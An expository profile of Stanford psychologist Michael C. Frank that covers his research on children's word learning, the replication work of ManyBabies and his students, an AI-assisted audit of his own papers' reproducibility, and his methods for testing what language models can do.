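# Michael C. Frank: child language research, open science and the evaluation of AI

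## Frank's career and his research on how children learn words

Michael C. Frank is a developmental psychologist at Stanford University who studies how young children learn to understand and use words. He runs experiments with children and adults, builds mathematical models of learning, and has spent much of the past decade assembling large open datasets on early language. He also helped found ManyBabies, a consortium of infant laboratories that repeat well-known studies together, and co-wrote the methods textbook *Experimentology*.

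Since 2023 Frank has also written about language models, the neural networks that learn to predict text and underlie chatbots. Child psychology is relevant to this subject for two reasons. Frank pointed out in an interview with Stanford Engineering that children were, until recently, the only learners that started without words and became fluent; language models are now a second case to compare them with. Researchers who study infants also have long experience working out what a mind can do when it cannot explain itself. In March 2026 the podcast Many Minds (2026) invited Frank and Gary Lupyan, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, to discuss what the latest AI reveals about the human mind.

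### Training, posts and awards

Frank came to the subject from philosophy. As an undergraduate in Symbolic Systems, Stanford's cognitive science major, he read a good deal of Ludwig Wittgenstein. In a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 171 Mike Frank*, he recalled that he found thinking about language unsatisfying as a way of doing research, and that mentors in psychology steered him towards experiments. He graduated in 2004, with a second degree in comparative literature, and moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where the psycholinguist Edward Gibson supervised his doctorate. His 2010 thesis, "Early word learning through communicative inference", was based on the idea that children learn words partly by working out what a speaker is trying to communicate, an idea he has held since.

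Stanford hired Frank as an assistant professor in 2010. According to his curriculum vitae, he became an associate professor in 2014 and a full professor in 2021, and has held the Benjamin Scott Crocker chair of human biology since 2023. Since 2020 he has directed both the Symbolic Systems Program and the Center for the Study of Language and Information. He leads the Stanford Language and Cognition Lab, where psychologists work with doctoral students in computer science. Stanford's short biography lists him as a past president of the Cognitive Science Society, while his curriculum vitae gives the title as chair of the governing board, with the dates 2018–2019.

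The same society gave him its Marr Prize for the best student paper in 2008 and its Glushko Dissertation Prize in 2011. He received the Early Career Impact Award of the Federation of Associations in Behavioral and Brain Sciences (FABBS) in 2017 and the Troland Research Award of the US National Academy of Sciences in 2020. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected him a member in 2024.

### Counting without number words

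Frank's early work with Gibson was about the old question of whether language changes how people think or only how they express their thoughts. Number is a good test case because people can estimate quantities without words. They can estimate how many birds are in a flock, with errors that grow as the flock grows, but estimation isn't enough to tell exactly 78 birds from exactly 79.

Researchers could study adults who lack number words among the Pirahã, a hunter-gatherer people of the Brazilian Amazon. In *Number as a cognitive technology* (2008), Frank, the linguist Daniel Everett, Evelina Fedorenko and Gibson first checked which number words the language has. They showed speakers small sets of objects, adding objects one at a time or taking them away, and asked how many there were. When the sets shrank, speakers used the supposed word for "one" for quantities well above one. The researchers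 concluded that Pirahã has no word for any exact quantity, including one.

They then gave Pirahã speakers several matching tasks. An experimenter set out a row of objects, and the participant had to set out the same number of a different object. Participants matched even the larger sets accurately when the first row was visible and easy to pair off item by item. They made mistakes when the experimenter hid the row, turned it so that they could no longer pair the objects by eye, or dropped the objects one by one into a can. The mistakes grew larger as the quantity increased, as one would expect if participants were estimating.

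This result counts against the strongest claim about language and number, that people without number words have no notion of exact equality. The Pirahã participants understood what an exact match was, but they had no way to retain an exact quantity over a delay or transfer it from one place to another. Frank and his co-authors therefore described number words as a technology that people invented for keeping track of quantities.

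Pirahã speakers differ from English speakers in many ways besides vocabulary, including schooling, so the comparison alone could not show that number words were responsible. In the paper that won the Marr Prize, English speakers did the same matching tasks while repeating recorded speech aloud, which kept them from counting in their heads. Like the Pirahã speakers, they matched visible rows well but estimated in the harder tasks. A fuller study in 2012 found that a non-verbal distraction of similar difficulty did not have the same effect, so the errors did not come simply from doing two things at once. It appears that people need to be able to use number words while taking in the quantity, not just know them.

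Frank (2013) later discussed some cases that were awkward for this view in a blog post. The physicist Richard Feynman found that he could count silently while doing other things but not while talking, whereas the statistician John Tukey could count and talk at once by picturing the digits as they turned over. Tukey's method suggests that a visual code can replace a spoken one. Ildefonso, a deaf man who grew up without any language, was a more puzzling case. According to his teacher, he learned single-digit addition before he learned to sign. Nobody recorded how accurate his sums were, but Frank still took the cases as a reason to think that exact number can be less conscious, and less like language, than he had supposed.

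### Learning words by inferring what a speaker means

Frank has called early word learning "the smallest big thing" because an experimenter can teach a child one word in a laboratory and check that the child has learned it, yet the process draws on memory, sound, grammar and social understanding. Word learning also poses a circular problem. Children who are just starting don't know the words or what an adult is talking about, and knowing either would make it easy to work out the other.

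One solution is to keep a tally. If "dog" turns up again and again when a dog is present, the learner links the two. But common words such as "the" turn up with everything, and adults often ignore most of the objects in a room. In 2009 Frank, Noah Goodman and Joshua Tenenbaum published a model that solves for both unknowns together. The learner in this model looks for the best lexicon, meaning a list of pairings between words and objects, by the rule

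P(lexicon | what the learner observed) ∝ P(what the learner observed | lexicon) × P(lexicon).

The last term favours short lexicons, so a new pairing must improve the fit enough to outweigh the added length. The middle term comes from a simple account of how people talk. In each situation, the speaker intends to refer to some of the objects present, or to none. Some of the speaker's words name an intended object, and the rest name nothing. Since the learner cannot see the intention, the calculation includes every possible intention, weighted by its probability. A lexicon scores well if it makes the observed utterances likely across all the situations.

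The model reproduces a habit that psychologists have often observed in children. A child who is shown a ball and an unfamiliar gadget and asked for "the dax" tends to choose the gadget. The model does this because of how it calculates probabilities, and it doesn't need the built-in rule in many theories that objects have only one name. If "ball" is the only word for balls, a speaker who means to name a ball says "ball" with probability 1. Adding "dax" as a second word for balls cuts that to 1/2, which makes every earlier use of "ball" less likely. Pairing "dax" with the gadget leaves those probabilities unchanged.

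Frank and his co-authors tested the model on annotated recordings of mothers playing with infants. A larger share of the word-object pairings it found were correct than with methods that only count how often words and objects occur together. The test was modest because people had coded by hand which objects were in view and the model learned only names for objects. It showed that the recordings contained information that a learner who reasons about intentions could use to learn words, but it did not show that children reason this way.

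In a 2021 study summarised in Stanford University's profile of Frank, Manuel Bohn, Frank and two colleagues had children aged two to five learn new words from three sources of information at once. A model that combined the sources by the rules of probability predicted the children's choices well. After comparing versions of the model, the researchers concluded that older children differ from younger ones mainly in being more sensitive to each source, not in how they combine the sources.

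### Listeners who expect speakers to be informative

The 2009 model does little to explain why a speaker picks one word over another. Frank and Goodman took up that question in *Predicting pragmatic reasoning in language games* (2012), a one-page paper in *Science*. They assumed that speakers choose helpful words and that listeners know this. Their approach became the Rational Speech Act model.

A speaker and a listener both see a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker has only one word to identify one of these objects, and says "blue". The word fits both blue objects equally well, so a listener who took it literally would guess between them with probability 0.5 each.

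A listener who thinks about the speaker also considers how informative each word is. "Blue" and "square" each fit two objects, so each gets a weight of 1/2. "Circle" and "green" each fit one object, so each gets a weight of 1. The speaker uses only words that fit the intended object and chooses among them in proportion to these weights.

| Object the speaker has in mind | Words that fit, with weights | Probability of saying "blue" |
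|---|---|---|
| Blue square | "blue" 1/2, "square" 1/2 | (1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/2) = 1/2 |
| Blue circle | "blue" 1/2, "circle" 1 | (1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1) = 1/3 |
| Green square | "green" 1, "square" 1/2 | 0, because "blue" does not fit |

The listener reasons backwards from the word to the object. If all three objects were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the speaker meant the blue square is 1/2 divided by the sum of the last column, or (1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/3 + 0) = 0.6. The probability for the blue circle is 0.4. A speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle", so "blue" is mild evidence for the square.

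The listener's probabilities also depend on how likely each object was to be the topic before the speaker said anything. If the circle were twice as eye-catching as the square, and so twice as likely a topic, its share would be 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 against 1/2 for the square, and the listener's probability for the blue square would drop to about 0.43. Frank and Goodman measured this prior probability by asking one group of people which object a speaker probably meant by a word in an unknown language. They asked another group to divide an imaginary $100 between the objects after hearing a known word. The model's predictions followed these bets closely, even though it had no adjustable numbers.

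People can use the same reasoning to learn a word. Suppose someone points to a dinosaur wearing a headband and a bandanna, next to one wearing only a headband, and says "this is a dinosaur with a dax". A helpful speaker would mention what sets the first dinosaur apart, so "dax" probably means the bandanna. In four experiments published in 2014, Frank and Goodman found that preschool children can make such inferences and that adults' judgments tracked the model's numerical predictions.

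Researchers have since extended the approach to exaggeration, vagueness and politeness. Its simplicity is a weakness, and Frank told Brain Inspired that people ask why he models talk about squares and circles when he could be looking at real data. In *Four papers I'm sad never to have published*, Frank (2024) described a manuscript that reported ten further experiments on the model but never got through peer review. He wrote that the model had many variants by the time he submitted the manuscript, and that some of his formal work was weaker than the experiments.

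### Vocabulary checklists and Wordbank

This modelling led Frank to work with large datasets. He wanted theories that covered many children and many languages, but according to his Jacobs Foundation profile, the available data were scarce and often came only from English.

Parents turned out to be the richest source of data. The MacArthur-Bates Communicative Development Inventory, or CDI, is a checklist where parents mark the words their child understands or says. The American English form for toddlers lists nearly 700 words, and other languages have their own versions, which researchers adapt to local life instead of translating word for word. For decades most laboratories kept their completed forms to themselves. Frank, Mika Braginsky, Daniel Yurovsky and Virginia Marchman built Wordbank to pool the forms in one format, with a website where anyone can plot how vocabulary grows or when children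 learn a given word. When the four published their book on the project in 2021, the database covered more than 75,000 children and 29 languages or dialects, and it has grown since.

The main result is that children differ widely. Stanford Magazine's *What the Kids Are Saying These Days* quotes the book's example that some 18-month-olds already say 50 to 75 words, while others say none and will not start until they are two or older. Relative to the typical vocabulary at each age, this variation is also about the same across languages. A theory of learning therefore has to explain the variation, which is one of the most stable facts about learning, as well as how the average child learns.

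Across languages, girls are also ahead of boys in early vocabulary, and the first ten words often include "mommy", "daddy", "hi", "no" and "ball". In 2019 Braginsky, Frank and colleagues used reports on over 32,000 children to study why some words are learned earlier than others, covering around 400 words in each of ten languages. The properties that predicted early learning were similar across languages but differed between types of word. In FABBS's *How Do Young Children Learn Language?* (2017), Frank drew the practical lesson that children who are just starting to learn names for things need to hear them often, whereas verbs and adjectives call for a clear and consistent context.

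All of this depends on parents' reports, which have well-known faults. Parents forget, and their beliefs about their child, or about particular kinds of words, can bias their answers. They can hear a child say "spoon" but have to guess whether the child understands it. Well-educated families are also over-represented in many of the samples. Frank's laboratory also pools data from a more direct test, eye-tracking experiments in which a child hears a word and the researcher records whether the child looks at the matching picture, but toddlers get bored and fussy after a few trials and their data are very noisy. Frank therefore compares several imperfect measures. In *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood*, Frank, Marchman and colleagues (2026) combined data from many studies and found that word recognition improves steadily from infancy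 to age five and is closely correlated with the size of a child's early vocabulary. That correlation would be hard to explain if the vocabulary measures were mostly noise.

Frank also studies variation among children beyond vocabulary, through LEVANTE, the Learning Variability Network Exchange. Research teams in different countries give children the same tasks, in areas including language, reasoning, mathematics and social understanding, and share the results in a common format. The project aims to measure how children differ from one another and how each child changes over time, which is hard to do in single studies that use their own tasks. Frank leads the project's data coordinating centre, and the Jacobs Foundation, a Swiss funder of research on children's learning, supports the project.

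### The blog

Frank's blog, *Babies Learning Language*, dates back to at least August 2013, when he posted *Crying as a feedback loop* (2013), which compares a baby's escalating cries to the squeal of a microphone too close to its speaker. He ended that post by asking readers for relevant research, and he has often used the blog to try out ideas before they are ready for a journal. It covers language learning, child development, experimental methods and open science. Its first months included instructions for building a head-mounted camera for infants and for running experiments on tablets, and an argument that criticising papers after publication works like a tax audit because it reaches only a few and relies on shame.

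He now posts less often, and a larger share of his posts concern AI. In October, Frank set out rules for his group in *My lab's AI policies and norms* (2026): people write every word of the papers, each paper discloses how its authors used AI, and an AI system reviews each paper before it goes to a journal. Two weeks later, in *An AI audit of my work's computational reproducibility* (2026), he reported the results of having AI agents check five years of his published papers.

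## Replication, reproducibility and error in Frank's open-science work

The 2026 audit continued work that Frank began more than a decade earlier on how far researchers can rely on published findings. A finding can go wrong in three ways. It may not recur when someone repeats the study with new participants, which is a failure of replication. Rerunning the analysis on the original data may not produce the reported numbers, which is a failure of computational reproducibility. Or the rerun may produce exactly the reported numbers, but they are wrong because the code contains a mistake.

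Frank recalled on his blog, Babies Learning Language, that he and a student spent part of his first year as an assistant professor trying to replicate a well-known study by one of his graduate advisers. They failed repeatedly, although they ended up thinking the finding was real. He wanted new graduate students to be able to pick a strong-looking study from a journal, replicate it and build on it, but in his experience they often couldn't.

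### Why results from infants are fragile

Infants can't follow instructions or say what they think, so researchers draw conclusions from where infants look, for how long, and what they reach for. These responses are brief and easily disturbed. Infants also lose interest after a few trials, and a single laboratory needs a lot of time and money to test many of them.

In *The ManyBabies Project*, Frank (2015) calculated how often infant studies of typical size would detect a real effect. Studies of looking time typically had about 20 infants per group. He assumed an effect size of 0.5, meaning that the average difference between two conditions is half the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If each of the 20 infants takes part in both conditions, the expected difference is about 2.2 (0.5 × √20) times its standard error, the typical size of chance variation in an average.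 By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when this ratio exceeds about 2, so a study would detect a real effect of this size only about 60% of the time. If the researchers also compare the infants with a control group, as Frank thinks they should, the added chance variation lowers the expected ratio to about 1.6 and the probability of detecting the effect to about 35%.

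Small samples also distort the results that journals publish. With 20 infants, an observed effect must exceed about 0.44 to be significant. If the true effect is smaller, every significant result overstates it, and studies without significant results often go unpublished.

### ManyBabies and child-directed speech

A large project had just repeated 100 studies from leading psychology journals, with a low rate of success. Frank thought a similar effort with infants would be impossible, so he proposed instead that many laboratories repeat a few studies together, as the ManyLabs projects had done with adults. The laboratories agree on a procedure, register their planned analysis, and then each test a share of the infants.

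One objection was that infant laboratories differ too much to follow a standard procedure. Frank replied that he wanted to measure those differences. Many researchers believed that details of setting and method explained why results varied between laboratories, but nobody had the data to check. He also wanted to include at least one finding that everyone expected to replicate, because if it didn't, the procedure would probably be at fault.

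The ManyBabies Consortium first studied infants' preference for child-directed speech, the high-pitched, melodic way many adults talk to babies. Its 2020 paper, *Quantifying Sources of Variability in Infancy Research Using the Infant-Directed-Speech Preference*, reported results from 67 laboratories and 2,329 infants aged 3 to 15 months. Every infant heard the same recordings of North American mothers talking about objects, either to their baby or to an adult. The researchers measured how long the infant looked at an unrelated image or light while each recording played.

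Infants looked for 8.2 seconds on average during child-directed speech and 7.4 seconds during adult-directed speech. The effect size was 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.42), whereas an earlier analysis that pooled 34 published experiments had estimated it at 0.67. The preference is real, but the new estimate is about half as large, and halving an effect roughly quadruples the number of infants a laboratory needs to detect it.

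Selective publication may have inflated the earlier figure, but the consortium's methods could also have lowered the new one. The recordings were less exaggerated than those in earlier studies, and the analysis included infants with as few as two usable trials. Requiring eight usable trials raised the effect to 0.48 but excluded many infants. Noisy data therefore seem to explain only part of the gap.

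The effect also depended on how a laboratory measured attention. It was 0.51 in laboratories where infants had to turn their heads towards a light or screen, 0.29 where a person timed their looks at a central screen, and 0.24 where an eye tracker did. It was larger in older infants and in those from North American English-speaking communities. Individual laboratories' results ranged from a strong preference for child-directed speech to a preference for adult-directed speech. With about 35 infants per laboratory and a true effect of 0.35, most results would fall between roughly 0 and 0.7 by chance alone. The consortium detected little variation beyond that, which is evidence against large hidden differences between laboratories, at least for this finding.

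### Helpers, hinderers and what a failed replication means

Later ManyBabies projects were less reassuring. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues reported that infants preferred a character who helped another up a hill to one who got in its way. Many psychologists took this as evidence that people begin to judge others' conduct in their first year. Hamlin's laboratory and at least one independent group later replicated the result, but according to a project description from Universidad Javeriana, three other studies did not.

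Thirty-seven laboratories tested about 1,000 infants for ManyBabies 4. Hamlin helped lead the project, which replaced the original live puppet show with videos. Kelsey Lucca and colleagues published the results in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025). Infants didn't show a preference for helpers at any age, or any preference in a comparison condition without the social element.

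The original finding could still be right if the replication's procedure was flawed. For example, the videos may have been too fast for infants to follow. Frank took this possibility seriously in *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024). Chance was an unlikely explanation, since the sample was large enough to detect effects much smaller than the original one, and he thought poor execution was unlikely too because the team had been careful. But all 37 laboratories used the same videos, so even with a thousand infants, the result was precise only for those videos and gave very little information about other stimuli.

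A good reply to the objection is that ManyBabies had chosen a video version that Hamlin had already used successfully. Also, if a group of specialists cannot design a procedure that reliably produces an effect, other researchers cannot build on it, even if it is real. Frank accepted that this would be an uncomfortable conclusion for the field. He still wanted to keep both explanations open, that the original result was a false positive and that nobody yet knows how to produce the effect reliably. To choose between them, researchers would need to repeat the study with many different videos and procedures, not just with more infants.

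*ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026) retested a 1999 finding by Gary Marcus and colleagues that suggested infants can learn abstract rules. Marcus's team played seven-month-olds syllables in a pattern such as "ga ti ti", then new syllables that either kept the pattern or broke it. In the first experiment, 15 of 16 infants listened longer when the pattern changed. *ManyBabies 3* analysed 650 infants from 30 laboratories and found strong evidence of no effect. Age, exposure to more than one language and the method of testing made no significant difference. This makes it harder to attribute the result to a poor choice of method, though the study used new syllables and so was not an exact replication.

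Larger samples also do little to improve the measurement of each child. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), a review of the consortium's first decade that Frank co-wrote, described a follow-up that looked for a link between infants' preference for child-directed speech and their later vocabulary. The researchers found none, but the same infant can score quite differently on two occasions, so the test could easily have missed a real link. The review also raised the problem of validity, the degree to which a test measures what researchers say it measures. An infant may look longer at something out of surprise, interest, confusion or preference, and each would imply something different about what the infant understands.

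### Eleven years of student replications

Studies with adults are easier to repeat, and Frank has gathered evidence about them through his teaching. Each student in his graduate methods course at Stanford chooses a published experiment, rebuilds it, registers an analysis plan and collects new data, usually online, within ten weeks. *Eleven years of student replication projects* (Boyce, Mathur and Frank, 2023) analysed 176 of these projects, most of them in psychology.

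The researchers rated each project's success on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.49, which they interpreted as a replication rate of about half. In 136 projects, they could compare the main numerical result with the original. If the original and the replication had measured the same effect, about 95% of the new results should have fallen within the range predicted from the original, but only 61 of the 136 (45%) did. Where the researchers could calculate standardised effect sizes, the median fell from 0.61 in the originals to 0.28 in the replications.

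Experiments in which each participant saw every condition did better than those that compared separate groups, with average scores of 0.65 and 0.36. Experiments that used several examples of the material in each condition averaged 0.59, against 0.36 for those with only one. The second comparison fits Frank's worry about relying on one set of videos, but these are only correlations, and the kinds of experiment also differed in other ways.

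The 49% figure is most useful as an estimate of the chance that a graduate student with limited time and money can repeat a published experiment well enough to build on it, which was Frank's original concern. Boyce and her co-authors did not conclude that half of the original findings were false. The typical student sample was a little smaller than the original, and some students moved a laboratory experiment online. In many of the failures, nobody could tell what had gone wrong.

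### Getting the same numbers from the same data

Rerunning an analysis should be much easier than repeating an experiment, because it requires no new participants. Frank and colleagues, including Tom Hardwicke, a specialist in research methods, did two studies of how often such reruns succeed. *Data availability, reusability, and analytic reproducibility* (2018) examined the journal *Cognition*, which had begun to require authors to share their data. The proportion of articles that said their data were available rose from 25% to 78%, but many of the datasets were incomplete or hard to understand.

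The team then tried to reproduce 1,324 reported values from 35 articles with usable data, allowing a margin of 10%. They reproduced every value they checked in 22 articles, but needed the authors' help for 11 of those. In the other 13 articles, they failed to reproduce at least one value even with the authors' help.

Hardwicke, Frank and colleagues (2021) found similar results in 25 *Psychological Science* articles that carried an open-data badge. They reproduced all the values they checked in nine articles without help and in six more with help from the original authors, or 60% in total. The most common obstacle was an unclear description of the analysis. The remaining discrepancies did not seem to undermine any article's main conclusions in either study.

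Newer articles in *Psychological Science* have similar problems. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports that independent teams checked 64 articles from 2024 and 2025. The teams could fully reproduce 58.2% from each article's final dataset, but only 28.4% from the raw data. Much of the difficulty came from steps before the main analysis, such as cleaning the data and deciding which participants to exclude.

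*Experimentology*, the free textbook that Frank wrote with Hardwicke, Maya Mathur and others, teaches students how to avoid these problems. It treats an experiment as a way to estimate the size of a causal effect, and it teaches students to make that estimate precise, unbiased and general. They learn to check that measures are reliable, use several examples of the experimental material, register the analysis in advance, and write reports in which code inserts the results directly into the text, so that nobody has to copy numbers by hand. The book also presents sharing data and code as an ethical duty to other scientists.

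### An audit of Frank's own papers

Frank had long required his laboratory to share code and data. In November 2026, he checked whether this requirement had worked by having AI agents, mainly Anthropic's Claude, examine every journal paper he had co-written in the previous five years. Of the 79 papers, 59 were empirical, and 58 of those had at least some shared code and data.

The agents could fully rerun the analyses in 31 of the 58 papers from the posted files. For all but one of the others, they could rebuild the analysis or start from intermediate results. They then tried to reproduce every number in each paper, and in 40 of the 58, at least one number was off by more than 10%.

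That failure rate is higher than in the journal studies, but the agents also checked far more numbers. Hardwicke's team checked an average of 30 to 40 values per article, while the median for Frank's papers was 155.

| Papers checked | Numbers checked | Papers with every checked number within 10% | Numbers off by more than 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 in *Cognition* (2018) | 1,324 | 22 (63%) | 64 (5%) |
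| 25 in *Psychological Science* (2021) | 789 | 15 (60%) | 37 (5%) |
| 58 by Frank and co-authors (2026) | More than 10,000 | 18 (31%) | About 2% |

When individual numbers are compared, Frank's papers do well against the others, though the methods differed and the agents had no help from the original authors. Frank judged most of the discrepancies minor, and none changed a paper's main claim. More than a quarter appeared to be typing errors. He was still disappointed, because a complete check before publication would probably have caught many of them.

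The agents also looked for mistakes in the calculations, and these results troubled Frank more. They flagged at least one possible error in more than half of the papers. In one secondary analysis, the authors had reported a difference between boys and girls the wrong way round. In another paper, a coding mistake had labelled many children with missing family information as coming from well-off, educated families, so the authors underestimated a set of effects by about 25%. The most serious case was a bug in training a computational model, which apparently produced a spurious result and undermined a complex analysis. Frank and the first author were still working out whether to correct or retract that paper.

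These findings are provisional because Frank had not checked most of the reports by hand and disagreed with some of the errors the agents flagged. Evidence from another field suggests that such flags can be fairly accurate. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to evaluate 120 problems that an AI system had found in conference papers, and the researchers judged only 1.7% incorrect. However, that system included a separate step to weed out false alarms, so the figure may not apply to Frank's audit.

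Frank's papers are not unusual in having problems. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) used AI to check the shared files for 4,452 economics articles and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices. Frank could find errors in his own work because he and his co-authors had made their files public, which is a strong argument for sharing files.

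Correct code doesn't guarantee a sound conclusion. The psychologist Dorothy Bishop (2026) pointed out in *Trust in data* that an analysis can reproduce perfectly even when the data are flawed or the method doesn't suit the question. Frank's agents raised some concerns of this kind, including claims that went beyond the results, but he found these harder to count because they depend on judgment.

### Rules for AI in the laboratory

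The laboratory rules Frank published two weeks before the audit address some of the same risks. He keeps AI-written text out of papers because he wants people to understand and direct the work, and he sees the rule as some protection against errors and fabrications by models. The rules allow AI to write other material, such as software documentation. Each paper's statement on AI use should ideally name the models and versions, and authors who used no AI must say so.

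Before requiring AI review, Frank tried it for several months on manuscripts he had already read, and was embarrassed by how much he had missed. Authors have to consider the suggestions but don't have to accept them all, since some will be wrong.

Other rules protect confidential material. Researchers must never give commercial models information that identifies participants, and they may give video, audio and other sensitive data only to models that run locally or to services that agree not to train on that data. Researchers who review manuscripts may not give them to a model unless the journal or conference allows it.

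Frank also wants his students to keep control of the code that AI agents write for them. Agents can build an experiment or a model quickly, but a project that grows too fast can accumulate errors that nobody notices. He tells students to record every change, write automated tests and question the agent about what it has done. If its answers surprise them, he advises them to stop and work out what they have misunderstood.

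## What a test must show before a language model is credited with an ability

In spring 2023, psychologists were arguing about whether language models could understand people's beliefs. Some models passed written versions of tests designed for children, but the psychologist Tomer Ullman reported that trivial changes to the stories in the tests made the models fail. That April, Frank explained in a social media thread what anyone would have to show to credit a model with such an ability.

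Frank first argued that a single output is weak evidence of what a language model can do. A model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually picks one partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Frank compared one output to one answer from one person. One child's answer to one question is too little evidence to judge what four-year-olds understand, and a screenshot of a chatbot's reply is no better as evidence of what the model can do.

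His next premise was that a claim about an ability is a claim about a construct, which a test is meant to measure but nobody can observe directly. An understanding of beliefs would show in countless situations, and a test samples only a few. Researchers therefore need many items and many outputs, with several wordings in case the model is reacting to a phrase and not to the problem. They also need evidence of validity, and a control condition that matches the test except that it doesn't require the ability. *Experimentology* gives much the same rules for studies with people.

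Collecting more outputs from a model can't make up for testing it on too few items. Asking about the same story a hundred times shows how consistently the model answers questions about that story, but not how it would do on another one. Frank saw the same weakness in ManyBabies 4, which used a single set of videos.

He later added two conditions. The test material should be absent from the model's training data, because a classic test and its answer may appear there many times. Researchers should also vary the model's settings, such as the temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses tokens.

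Frank said that these rules do not settle whether models have such abilities. They also apply to sceptics, since one silly mistake is only one output. He made the broader case in *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models* (2023), which compares studying a model to meeting an alien intelligence. It is unclear what abstractions lie behind a model's behaviour, and he proposed using the methods of developmental psychology alongside the usual computational ones.

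### False beliefs and false photographs

In a standard false-belief story, Anna puts a key in a drawer and leaves the room, and Ben moves the key to a box. The reader is asked where Anna will look for it, and the right answer is the drawer. In the matching control story, Anna photographs the key in the drawer before Ben moves it, and the reader is asked where the key is in the photograph. The answer is again the drawer. Both stories require the reader to keep track of where the key was before Ben moved it, but only the first question is about what a person believes.

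Suppose a researcher writes 40 new stories of each kind, words each story in three ways and collects ten outputs per wording, for a total of 1,200 outputs per kind of story. The scores below are invented.

| Belief stories correct | Photograph stories correct | What the researcher can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | The model can report an outdated state of affairs. Nothing here is specific to minds. |
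| 60% | 90% | The model has particular trouble with beliefs. |
| 90% | 60% | Something helps the model with beliefs in particular. |

Equal scores don't prove that the model lacks an understanding of beliefs, because it might use one general ability for both kinds of story. They might also come from a habit of naming the first place mentioned. The researcher could check for that habit with stories in which Anna watches Ben move the key to the box, so that the right answer is the box.

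False-belief stories are common in writing about psychology and false-photograph stories are rarer, so the model may have been trained on more false-belief stories. That could explain the result in the last row, which otherwise looks like the best evidence for an understanding of minds. This is why Frank wanted to test models on material absent from their training data.

### How a test can hide an ability

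A test can also make a model look less capable than it is. Infants under about nine months don't search for hidden objects, and Jean Piaget concluded that they don't know the objects still exist. Many later researchers thought that infants do know, but forget the object or can't coordinate the movements needed to reach it. Memory and movement are task demands here, meaning that the test requires them in addition to the ability being tested.

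In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) asked whether task demands affect language models as well as children, and whether they affect weaker models more, as they do younger children. They distinguished task demands from difficulty. Using larger numbers makes an arithmetic test more difficult, whereas turning the sums into word problems adds demands unrelated to arithmetic.

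They tested 13 open models from five families, with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). None had received further training to follow instructions. Each of the four tasks came in two formats.

| Ability | Task | Format with more demands | Format with fewer demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Continue a pattern of digits | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of given answers |
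| Reflective reasoning | Resist a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the right and tempting answers |
| Word prediction | Predict the last word of a passage | Ask which word comes next, then measure the right word's probability | Measure the right word's probability directly |
| Grammar | Tell a grammatical sentence from a nearly identical ungrammatical one | Ask which is more correct | Compare the two sentences' probabilities |

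Researchers can measure word and sentence probabilities directly, without the model having to understand a question, because they use numbers it calculates anyway.

Models generally did better in the formats with fewer demands, and the gap between formats tended to shrink as models grew. For the tasks scored as right or wrong, Hu and Frank measured the gap in log odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of correct to incorrect answers. On this scale, a rise from 90% to 95% correct is nearly four times as large as a rise from 50% to 55%. The link between model size and the gap was statistically significant for analogies (p = 0.009), word prediction (p = 0.005) and, barely, grammar (p = 0.046), but not for reflective reasoning. In some comparisons, notably within the Pythia family, the gap hardly changed with size.

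Hu and Frank then tested one model, OLMo 7B, at ten points during its training. On analogies and word prediction, the model showed the ability earlier when the test format made fewer demands. A researcher who used only the more demanding format might think the ability had appeared late, when part of the change was that the model had become better at handling the format.

They suggested that larger models have more resources for interpreting a question or retaining an intermediate result. They did not look inside the models to check this, but *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) reports a result consistent with it. The weakest model scored 20% or less on a memory test that requires recalling an item from two or three steps back. The researchers concluded that it failed because it did not understand the task, rather than because its memory was limited.

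### The gap in newer models

Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, repeated the grammar comparison in 101 languages with more recent models. In the seven languages with the most text on the web, comparing probabilities scored 47 percentage points higher than asking the model for Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, and 7 points higher for the version with 27 billion. These versions had not been trained to follow instructions.

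In the newer Gemma 4 family, the gap reversed. Across all the languages, the largest model averaged 84% when asked and 86% by its probabilities before instruction training, and 82% and 76% afterward. The reversal came mainly from the fall in the probability score, not from any improvement in the model's answers.

*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) found a clearer advantage for prompting when it tested whether models understand emphasis. "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" and "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" make different claims, and only one of them fits a given situation. Small models did better when they were scored by the probabilities they assigned to the sentences, as Hu and Frank would predict. But the largest Gemma 4 model chose the right sentence up to 95% of the time when a prompt gave it both, well above its score based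 on probabilities.

Pasternak proposed that models seldom produce capitals or bold type unprompted, so a sentence's probability reflects its style as well as its meaning. Replacing the usual emphasis with random symbols did lower the probability scores more than the forced-choice scores. Probability scores are therefore also affected by things other than the ability being tested, and researchers can't assume that measuring probabilities is always the purer test.

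### Children and models on the same tasks

*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026), which Frank co-authored, directly compares 22 models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Germany and Canada. It uses tasks and data from LEVANTE, an international project that Frank helps run. The tasks cover mathematics, vocabulary, sentence understanding, theory of mind (reasoning about other people's beliefs and emotions), mental rotation of shapes, and matrix reasoning (completing a pattern of pictures). All the models can process images as well as text, and most are open.

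The researchers followed several of Frank's rules. In English, every model answered each item at least ten times, with the answer options in a different order each time. The researchers also tried many prompts beforehand. Detailed instructions that helped larger models often hurt smaller ones, so the main experiments used one short prompt.

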